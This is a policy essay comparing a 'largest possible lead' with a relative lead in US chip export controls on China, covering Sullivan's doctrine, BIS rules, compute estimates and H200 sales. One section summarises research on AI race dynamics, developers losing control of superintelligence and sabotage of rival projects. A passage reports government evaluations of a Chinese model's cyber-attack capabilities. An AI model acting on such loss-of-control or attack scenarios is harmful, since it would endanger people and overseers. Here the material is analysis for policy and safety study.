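# Should US technology controls seek the largest possible lead over China or only a relative one?

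## From a two-generation lead to the largest possible one

The United States uses export controls to restrict the sale to China of advanced computer chips, including those that train and run artificial intelligence, and of the machines that make chips. A company that wants to ship a controlled item to China needs an export license, which is the government's permission for that sale. Officials can grant the license, refuse it or attach conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules, keeps the list of controlled items and enforces the controls. Other departments, including Defense and State, help review applications.

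Most uses of these chips are commercial, but some are military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the central rule in this history, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China uses advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to improve autonomous military systems, to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to track its own citizens. Chipmaking equipment also matters because a country that can make advanced chips at home does not need another country's license to get them.

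US officials have had two ideas of how far behind technology controls should keep China. A relative lead means staying a set distance ahead and letting China buy technology at least that far behind the best. The largest possible lead means widening the gap in a chosen technology as far as possible. For decades officials pursued a relative lead, mostly without writing it down. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced that the aim was now the largest possible lead. Since 2025 the second Trump administration has partly returned to a relative lead by allowing sales of AI chips that lag behind the best.

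### Lead time and the sliding scale

The older aim has Cold War roots. In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, produced the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, usually known as the Bucy report. The task force wanted controls to protect "lead time", the length of time by which the United States was ahead of the communist countries. It considered lead time extremely perishable. The leading country has to work out each improvement for itself, while the country behind gains from both its own work and the general spread of knowledge, so the gap tends to close regardless of controls.

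The task force derived a licensing rule from this. Where both countries were making small, steady improvements along the same path, which it called evolutionary, officials should compare what the buyer would gain from a sale now with what it would soon achieve alone, and could approve the sale once the difference was small. Where the United States had made a revolutionary jump, officials should refuse to transfer any of its key elements. The task force also wanted a shorter control list, focused on manufacturing know-how and a few critical machines instead of finished products.

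Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, read the Bucy report as a plan to preserve a relative advantage, not to stop Soviet or Chinese progress altogether. That reading seems right for evolutionary technologies but fits revolutionary ones less well. For those, the task force wrote of maximizing lead time, which is close to what Sullivan asked for 46 years later.

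The sliding scale was the practice of raising the limit on what China could buy as the best technology advanced. The government did this openly with high-performance computers. It required a license to sell China any computer above a threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Presidents changed the threshold from time to time as computers improved, according to a 2002 report on computer exports by GAO, Congress's audit office.

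For chipmaking equipment the practice was unwritten, and the best record of it is GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The chip industry counts generations by the size of the smallest features on a chip, so a move from 0.35 to 0.25 microns is one generation. In March 2001 the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration told GAO that the government used controls to keep China at least two generations behind, which then meant about three to four years. Commerce, Defense and State all replied that this was not US policy, but Commerce wrote in the same comments that it limited certain equipment exports to two generations behind the state of the art.

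The practice did not keep China two generations behind. In 1986 Chinese plants made chips with features of 5 microns when American plants had reached 1 micron, a gap of seven to ten years. By 2001 Chinese plants had reached 0.18 microns and American plants 0.13, a gap of two years or less, or about one generation. One reason is that the US government blocked very few exports. In fiscal years 1997 to 2000 it denied 0.4 percent, by value, of the chipmaking equipment it reviewed for sale to China. Another is that other countries sold similar equipment. When Commerce stopped a New Jersey firm, Emcore, from selling a deposition machine to a Chinese institute in 1998, the institute bought a similar one from Aixtron in Germany. GAO also found that Commerce had not completed a study since 1987 of what China could buy elsewhere. In a 2008 update, GAO still put China one generation behind.

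This history makes the two aims harder to compare. Officials wanted to keep Chinese chipmaking two generations behind, but they rarely succeeded. That record is evidence against the way they ran the policy at least as much as against the idea of a relative lead.

### Sullivan's speech

Sullivan announced the change on September 16, 2022, at a technology summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project. The passage on export controls is only a few sentences long. In the text that the White House published, he asked officials to revisit the "longstanding premise" of keeping "relative" advantages in certain key technologies. The old approach was a "sliding scale", which "said we need to stay only a couple of generations ahead." He then dismissed it: "That is not the strategic environment we are in today." The new aim took one sentence. "Given the foundational nature of certain technologies,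 such as advanced logic and memory chips," he said, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible." (Logic chips process data and memory chips store it.)

His main reason was that computing is "foundational". Advances in it, he argued, lead to discoveries in nearly every science, to economic growth and to more modern armed forces, so an advantage in computing creates advantages in other fields. He also described a competitor set on overtaking American technology and ready to spend almost without limit to do it. In his view, the controls that the United States and its allies had placed on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could not only prevent sales but also impose costs on an adversary and, in time, weaken it on the battlefield.

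The Russian example is relevant to whether controls can hurt, not to how large a gap to seek. Sullivan gave no figure for the gap, no date for reviewing it and no estimate of its cost to American sellers. The fuller case for the new aim came mostly from other people.

Earlier in the speech he had named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as three families of technology in which leadership was a national security imperative. But he asked for the largest possible lead only in "certain technologies", and his two examples were both chips. He introduced them with "such as", which leaves the list open, and readers have disagreed ever since about how far it extends.

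Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official whose law clients included many of the affected firms, called the speech "transformational" in Schneider and Zhang's interview *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (2022). He explained that since the end of the Cold War, export controls had mostly required an identifiable link between the item and a weapon. Officials would ask, for example, whether a chip could withstand radiation or whether a component worked at a frequency that military radars use. Sullivan's aim required only that a technology be the base on which someone could later build weapons. Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) observes more sharply that, for advanced chips and supercomputers, the new aim nearly erased the line between civilian and military uses.

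### The October 2022 rule

BIS turned the aim into numbers three weeks later, on October 7, 2022. An AI chip needed a license for export to China if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing power of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the length of each operation in bits. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. The second threshold was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second.

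For chip factories in China, BIS listed the thresholds in its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). American suppliers needed a license to equip a plant that made any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below with "non-planar" transistors, which stand up from the surface of the chip instead of lying flat;
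- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at a half-pitch (a measure of feature size) of 18 nanometers or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS would refuse them unless the applicant gave it strong reason not to. BIS would decide case by case for plants in China that belonged to multinational companies.

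These figures stay at their 2022 levels until BIS amends them, even if the best chips improve. Rhodium Group anticipated this in *Running Target*, a research note from the weeks before the rule. It inferred that the White House wanted to freeze China at 14 nanometers, a level at which the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could already produce chips, instead of letting the limits keep pace with innovation. After the rule came out, Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, also described its goal as a freeze, and as a departure from the unwritten strategy of keeping China a few generations behind.

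Suppose that performance doubles with each generation. A sliding scale of two generations always leaves the buyer with a quarter of the best performance, because the limit doubles whenever the best chip does. After three generations, the best chip is eight times as fast as today's. If the limit has stayed at its present level, the buyer then has an eighth of a quarter, or one thirty-second, of the best performance. The table gives each step, counting today's limit as 1.

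| Generations from now | Best chip | Sliding limit | Buyer's share of the best | Frozen limit | Buyer's share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/32 |

The two policies are identical on the first day. A freeze looks moderate when officials adopt it but becomes severe without any new decision, at a rate that depends on how fast the leader improves.

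The fractions hold only if the buyer has no better source, whether smugglers or its own factories. They also compare single chips. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together to increase total computing power (compute), which is why BIS included the limit on data exchange. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the rule rested on the assumption that AI capability comes from processing power and the ability to network many chips. But the main control covered only chips that met both thresholds, so one with ample processing power and a slightly slower connection fell outside it.

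Freezing the limit does not literally maximize the lead. Officials who wanted only the largest lead would keep lowering the limit or ban every AI chip. BIS left weaker chips on sale but dropped any promise that the limit would rise.

### The yard and the fence

Alongside the new aim, the Biden team used an older slogan, "small yard, high fence", for a policy of strictly controlling only a few technologies. People often confuse the question of how many technologies to control (the yard) with the question of how large a gap to seek in each (the fence). The answers can vary independently. A government could control a thousand items and seek a two-year gap in each, or control one item and seek the widest gap it can get.

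So Sullivan could hold both positions without contradiction. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech five days after the rule, he called the restrictions "carefully tailored" and noted that think tanks had talked of a small yard and a high fence for years. "We are now implementing it," he said. He said the yard had to include chokepoints for foundational technologies, the places in a supply chain where a few firms control something everyone needs.

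Two years later, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024), Sullivan still maintained that the fence was high, "as it should be", and that the yard was small, with no wish to expand it "needlessly". He also listed four questions that the administration asked before it imposed a control. Is the technology foundational to national security? Does the United States have a distinct advantage in it that competitors will try hard to close, or is it behind and open to coercion? Can competitors find immediate substitutes? How broad a coalition would support the control? These are sensible tests for which technologies to control, but they don't help an official decide how strict the controls should be or when a gap has become large enough.

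Critics doubted that the controls would stay narrow. Days after the September speech, William Reinsch, a trade specialist, argued in CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* that Sullivan was abandoning the long-standing policy of "higher fences around a smaller number of items", and that a return to controls as broad as those of the Cold War could hurt the American companies on which future innovation depended. Strictly speaking, this misreads the speech, since Sullivan sought the largest possible lead only in certain technologies. But he had also held up the Russian controls as a model, and those were about as broad as controls get, so the worry was reasonable. Rhodium Group raised a related concern that officials were treating human rights, supply chains and data privacy as national security issues, and that a more hawkish administration could use the same tools more widely.

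Sullivan did not count everything the administration restricted as part of the yard. At Brookings he defended its action against Chinese technology in internet-connected cars, but he classed it as a way to protect data and infrastructure rather than as an export control. The yard is therefore bigger if one counts every restriction on technology trade with China instead of only controlled exports.

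Chips are better evidence that a high fence tends to enlarge the yard. To keep advanced chips from China, BIS also had to control the machines that make them and the Americans who service those machines. Wolf acknowledged that the rule reached several layers back in the supply chain, but still judged it narrow because BIS had tried to avoid restricting trade in ordinary, older chips. But the article he wrote with Rasser two months later explained that one part of the rule barred sending American parts, software and technology to China to make chipmaking equipment of any kind, including equipment for the oldest and simplest chips.

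## The case for the largest possible lead

Others have argued for Sullivan's aim from three premises: computing power decides who leads in AI, and more of it is always needed; denying China chips and chipmaking equipment widens the gap; and the United States can turn a longer lead into security or safety. The last premise gets the least attention, but without it a moderate lead would do just as well.

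### The lead in chips

The estimate that advocates cite most often comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favors tight controls. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) projected that in 2026 US companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce between 62,000 and 160,000.

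For the American figure, the analysts started with an estimate of the Nvidia AI chips in use at the end of 2024 and added 2025 production, inferred mainly from Nvidia's revenue. They assumed that this stock would grow 2.3 times during 2026, which means 4.34 million new B300-equivalents. To include the other American companies, they divided by 0.63, Nvidia's share of the packaging capacity that nearly all US AI chips need. For Huawei, they converted two outside forecasts, a low one from the research firm SemiAnalysis and a high one from Bloomberg, into B300s by processing performance.

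The growth factor of 2.3 is the least certain of these numbers, but the conclusion does not depend on it. If the stock of Nvidia chips only doubled, the American total would be about 5.3 million, still 33 times IFP's highest estimate for Huawei. The research group Epoch AI has since estimated Huawei's 2026 output, based on its memory supply, at the equivalent of 880,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. That is roughly 230,000 B300s at IFP's conversion rate, well above IFP's range. But Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia is also higher, at 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output is still less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

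The usual source on the quality of individual chips is Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire used the product roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025 to compare the best chip each company sold or planned to sell. Nvidia's best was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and he expected it to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. These figures rest on company plans and paper specifications, so the 2027 figure could easily be wrong. It is harder to doubt that the gap will widen, because Huawei's own roadmap had its 2026 chips performing worse than the one it already sold.

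IFP argues that no amount of compute would be enough because a country can always find more uses for it: training larger models, testing new research ideas, supporting more AI companies and running more copies of a finished model. But each additional unit of compute extends the lead by less. McGuire estimates that the computing power used in a leading training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. If training runs grow in proportion to a country's total compute, then having five times as much as a rival gives a lead of about 13 months, ten times about 19 months and twenty times about 25. Each doubling adds about six months but requires twice as much additional compute as the one before.

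In *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues that companies with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. It adds that AI systems are starting to do some of this research themselves. If so, an advantage in compute could grow by itself instead of tapering off. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about AI research and cannot be inferred from the chip figures.

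### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese models are closer behind American ones than one would expect if compute decides who leads. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, they have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

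In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in one test of web-page coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstated the evidence in its headline. A week later the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. In a test of exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 attempts, while the strongest models succeeded in an average of 20 of 41.

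The gap on general tests had become small by the fall. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), published in South Korea's Electronic Times on October 26, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points below the best American model. Points do not convert neatly into months, but Epoch AI offers a rough guide. Since January 2026, it has found the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to be four months behind the best closed ones. Many strong open-weight models are Chinese, but this comparison is between types of release, not countries, so CAISI's figure of eight months is the latest direct measurement in units of time. Since then, the gap has probably been smaller on general tests and larger in cyber operations.

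The small gap is less puzzling if Chinese developers also use foreign chips. Anthropic attributes the gap's size to smuggled chips, remote access to chips in other countries, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In IFP's scenarios for 2026, American companies acquire 31 times as much compute as Chinese ones if no US chips reach China, but only between 11 and 12 times as much if smugglers divert 4 percent of US chips. Chip production therefore overstates the American advantage in chips that developers can use.

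In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, a compute specialist then at the research organization RAND, expected Chinese models to match American ones on benchmarks. He thought this mattered less than people assumed, because total compute also determines how widely a country can use AI. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI agents in its companies, laboratories and armed forces.

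Heim's argument seems right for economic growth and for research that needs many agents working at once. It works less well for dangers that a few copies of a model could cause. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. Heim's argument also redefines the lead as the difference in how much AI each country can run, so anyone who accepts it should stop defending controls by the number of months between models.

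### Whether denial widens the gap

In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published days after the October 2022 rule, Gregory Allen wrote that the United States had gone beyond trying to stay two generations ahead and was now trying to push Chinese chipmaking below its existing level.

He took seriously the complaint that a ban on AI chips alone would hand Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese competitors. He answered that the administration had also blocked the ways around the ban by restricting chip design software, chipmaking machines and their parts. On this account, the controls depend on one another, and a government that enforces only the chip ban may help the industry it wants to hold back.

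Allen also explained why officials had stopped trying to separate military buyers from civilian ones. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military university that builds supercomputers. The university bought them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers. That is a good reason for a countrywide rule, but such a rule can still have a sliding limit. Allen was mostly describing the policy and did not try to show that the largest possible lead is better than a merely large one.

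David Feith (2026) argued for denial more directly in *AI and the American Dream*. Feith, who worked on technology policy in both Trump administrations, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that compute was likely to be the decisive factor and that controls were making China fall further behind. He considered chipmaking equipment perhaps the most important item to control. He took his figures for the gap from IFP and McGuire and did not measure it independently.

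Feith responded to the argument that controls push China to build its own industry by saying that China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, where it faced no comparable controls. These cases show that Beijing wants self-reliance even without controls, but they don't show whether controls change how fast China achieves it.

Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, have disagreed about what to deny China. Paul Scharre's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) argues that Washington should withhold chipmaking equipment but keep China dependent on American chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by his colleagues Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, focuses on stopping banned chips from reaching China. Both positions are compatible with a large lead in manufacturing.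 But only Grunewald and Fist treat Chinese access to American compute as the problem, so CNAS as a whole can't be counted as supporting the largest possible lead.

McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. This supports the claim that denying China chips limits its compute. It is less certain that denial also holds back Chinese models, because distillation lets a developer benefit from compute it does not have. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters story from November, raises the possibility that the growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. Anthropic answers that distillation also requires a minimum amount of compute, so tighter controls would impair it too.

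The best recent evidence comes from late November 2026. By then Washington had restricted Chinese access to overseas data centers, a gap that Feith had complained about in June, and OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distill. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that these measures were delaying major Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expected that interval to reach twelve months or more if it lost all overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

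As a rough calculation, suppose that each new Moonshot model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out. If the company releases a model every six months, it is ten months behind just before the next release and seven months behind on average. With a release every twelve months, those figures rise to sixteen and ten. The national gap would grow by less, because other Chinese companies would release models in between. Moonshot was also predicting its response to a complete cutoff that had not happened, and the two American measures arrived too close together to separate their effects. Still, this is evidence that denying access can slow Chinese developers when it covers rented chips and model outputs as well as exports.

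### What a longer lead is for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made both the security argument and the safety argument. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) contrasts a world in which the United States and China both have very powerful AI with one in which only the United States and its allies do. He argues that export controls could decide which comes about. The American lead might be temporary at first, but AI systems that help build better AI systems could make it last.

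In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic develops the same contrast into two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would restrain, expects the longer lead to deter aggression, attract allies and give Washington leverage over Beijing.

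The case for the largest possible lead depends largely on timing. If one short period settles the competition, a large lead during that period justifies large sacrifices later. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, attacks this assumption and questions why Amodei's date for transformative AI moved from 2026–27 to 2028. That complaint is weak, since Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems to have arrived by 2028, which is consistent with the earlier date. But the broader doubt about whether one short period will be decisive is fair. If the competition continues for decades, the important questions are whether the United States can keep its lead and what it would have to give up to do so.

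The safety argument is that a larger lead gives a developer a larger safety margin, which is the time it can spend on testing and security and still finish first. A developer that is a year ahead has up to a year for this work, while one that is a month ahead has up to a month. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei described the time gained from chip controls as a buffer that democracies could use to build powerful AI more carefully.

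*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this idea mathematically. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

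Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its safety to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it accepts defeat, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Accepting defeat is at least as good if *s* is at most *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to *d*/*e*, capped at 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. At full enmity (*e* = 1), this limit is *d*, so the leader can slow down by as much as it is ahead. A lead of 0.3 then leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 leaves 40 percent.

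The formula favors a longer lead, but safety also depends on enmity. If strict controls increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the level of safety that the leader could maintain would fall from 0.5 to 0.44. In the model, then, a policy can widen the lead and still make the race more dangerous. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China, so the model is not enough to determine whether controls help.

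Another problem is that *d* is the distance to the nearest rival, whoever that is. A two-year lead over China does not let an American company slow down if another American company is two months behind it. Amodei acknowledged this and proposed common rules for companies within democracies. Feith, by contrast, told senators that export controls fit well with light regulation at home. Under his version of the policy, the United States would gain the time but have no means of making its companies use it for safety.

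The measured gap may also be a poor guide to how long a leader could pause. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other channels. If most Chinese progress depends on copying American models, a pause in America would slow China as well, and an eight-month lead could allow a longer pause. If most of it is homegrown, the lead would run out in eight months.

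Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Supporters of a race usually believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but if Chinese leaders believe this too, they have reason to attack before they lose. Haste also makes it more likely that developers lose control of the system, and a winning government would hold enough power to threaten its own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better under an agreement to hold back, provided that each could verify the other's compliance.

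Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect a rival to respond to a bid for dominance by sabotaging the leader's AI projects, through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centers. They still want governments to keep advanced chips away from dangerous actors, but they give reason to doubt that a wider gap is always safer. They expect the US to provoke China as it nears an overwhelming advantage, whereas Anthropic expects such an advantage to deter China. Evidence about chips can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how Chinese leaders would behave in a situation that has never occurred.

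The safety argument also depends on the leader slowing down. Amodei's two-part essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is cited by tilmanr and Schaeffer in favor of slowing development. But Anthropic's May paper, the fullest public case for a 12-to-24-month lead, includes no pledge to spend any of those months on safety. In it, Anthropic asks policymakers to tighten chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI, and says a close race would put more pressure on companies to release models early.

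## The case for a relative lead: selling China older chips

The second Trump administration began by tightening the controls. In April 2025 it announced a ban on the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the existing limits. A few months later it allowed the sales, and in December 2025 it approved sales of the H200, a much better chip. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, points out that Washington had long refused to negotiate over national security controls, whereas this administration used them as a tool of trade policy.

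By Nvidia's specifications, the H20 performs about 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H200 about 2,000 trillion. The H20's fast memory partly makes up for its slower processing and, as Feith told senators, suits it to running finished models on a large scale. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 of 2022 but more memory. When Trump approved its sale to China, it was one generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's best line, which he still barred China from buying. Before 2022, officials had aimed for a two-generation lead over China.

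Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the US government, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). He called the payment a tariff, and critics have questioned whether it is legal.

In January 2026 BIS turned the decision into a rule. Officials would review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. BIS capped shipments of each chip at half of that chip's US sales. It also required exporters to certify that their Chinese customers screened their own users to keep the military from getting access.

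### Why sell at all

David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto czar, argued that Washington keeps leverage over Chinese AI if it runs on American chips, and loses that leverage if strict controls push China to build its own. In his view, the controls had already handed market share to the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H20 on CNBC in July 2025 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He said the aim was to stay a step ahead of what China could build, so that Chinese developers would keep buying American chips and become addicted to American technology.

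Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has an obvious interest in selling chips to China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, Huang (2026) argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. This is a relative lead, but it has no minimum size, so a head start of one month and a margin of one chip would satisfy it.

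Lutnick's reasoning also differs from the older case for a relative lead. Under the Bucy report's rule, officials could approve the sale of technology that the buyer would soon make alone. But selling China a chip it could soon make itself would create little dependence on Nvidia. To keep Chinese developers buying, Nvidia has to offer something clearly better than Huawei's chips, and the better it is, the more it adds to China's capabilities. The H200 meets Lutnick's standard but not the Bucy report's. Feith noted in June 2026 that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind the H100, the H200's predecessor.

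### Beijing's response

Chinese officials were reluctant to let companies buy chips on these terms. After the July 2025 reversal, they told companies not to buy H20s, citing security concerns. When Trump approved H200 sales, they called emergency meetings and told big technology companies to pause their orders. They later gave some companies conditional approval, and Khawam reports that they also required these companies to buy Chinese chips.

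Some H200s reached China, though none had arrived by April 2026, according to Feith. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times.

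Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000 H200s, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. Regulators allowed shipments to Hong Kong, but this helped little because Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, if Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, is correct. Reported deliveries total about 20,000 chips, roughly 2 percent of what the cap would allow.

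Early in 2026 McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the older chips Trump had offered was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Feith suggested that some officials may have wanted to force Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, while others may have been holding out for Blackwells or already had better chips from smugglers and overseas purchases. By August protecting Huawei looked like the stronger motive, since Beijing was still steering most of the chips away from the mainland eight months after Trump's offer, though it might have done the same if it was holding out for Blackwells.

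Beijing can overrule Chinese developers' choice of chips, which weakens the dependence argument. Sacks and Lutnick assumed that developers would decide what to buy and that many would choose Nvidia. Their code already runs on Nvidia's software, and moving it to Huawei's takes work.

The leverage Sacks wanted also tends to undermine itself. Washington has leverage only if it might cut off the supply, and its ban on the H20 in April 2025 had just shown that it might. That risk gave Beijing a good reason to treat American chips as a stopgap. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

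### What limits Huawei

US chip sales to China can take customers from Huawei only if Huawei has chips to spare. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, an H200 adds to China's compute without reducing Huawei's sales.

Most of the evidence suggests that China is short of chips. Khawam writes that Chinese chipmakers cannot produce as many as the country's AI companies need, and those companies have asked for millions of American chips. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20 percent at most, mainly because of the lack of compute.

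A rough calculation shows that Huawei is far from losing sales to the H200. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-class chips. Adding 900,000 H200s, the most the cap allows, would bring the supply to about 1.8 million. If Chinese companies want at least two million, they would still buy everything Huawei makes. Cambricon and other Chinese designers also supply chips, so the margin is thinner than this, but Huawei would have to be much closer to meeting demand before H200s displaced many of its chips.

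James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips have cornered the Chinese market and that the H200 came too late for Nvidia. This is consistent with the evidence of a shortage, because if Beijing keeps most foreign chips out, Chinese companies will have nearly the whole market however few chips they make.

Huang has a better argument about the long run. In EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), he warns that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. A company with guaranteed customers can raise money for factories more easily, and engineers with no alternative to its chips will fix the problems in its software. This could happen even while Huawei sells every chip it can make.

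But Beijing can still use its own import licenses to protect Huawei, even if Washington approves exports. Where Beijing makes companies buy Chinese chips alongside American ones, an H200 sale also brings a Chinese chipmaker an order. Feith told senators that looser controls would subsidize Chinese self-reliance instead of preventing it. His claim seems too strong in general, but it fits these tied purchases.

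The displacement argument will get stronger if Chinese factories ever come close to meeting demand. A shortage of chipmaking equipment is one of the main things holding them back, so anyone who wants to sell China chips to weaken Huawei has a strong reason to keep that equipment from China. Scharre's position, which combines chip sales with equipment controls, is more consistent on this point than loosening controls generally.

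### Money for American research

Advocates of sales also argue that Chinese customers help pay for the next generation of American chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 900,000 H200s would bring in $27 billion, of which the US government would take $6.75 billion. The 20,000 that reportedly arrived would be worth $600 million at that price.

Nvidia does not seem short of money for research. In *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, Stan (2026) reported in August that the company still forecast no data-center revenue from the country, although Faisal puts its sales of less advanced chips there at $2.4 billion in the latest quarter. Even so, Nvidia's share price reached a record in October.

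Manufacturers of chips and memory have struggled to keep up with demand for AI, according to an S&P Global analysis that ABC News cites. When a company can sell everything it makes, a Chinese order mostly replaces another customer's. The order adds to research spending only if the Chinese buyer pays more, and the buyer would have to pay a third more just to offset the 25 percent of the sale that the government takes.

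Feith objected on different grounds, arguing that Nvidia's share of the Chinese chip market is the wrong thing to maximize. Chinese companies could use American chips to train better models and build stronger cloud services, then sell these in other countries in competition with American ones. Huang argues that the world should run on American technology, but it could end up running on Chinese models and cloud services built with American chips.

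### How much is 900,000 chips?

Under the January cap, China could buy nearly 900,000 H200s. Khawam says this is about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, and enough to train models as good as the best American ones of the time. Defenders of the policy can reply that it is only a few percent of American output. The exact figures depend on how many H200s one counts as equal to a better chip.

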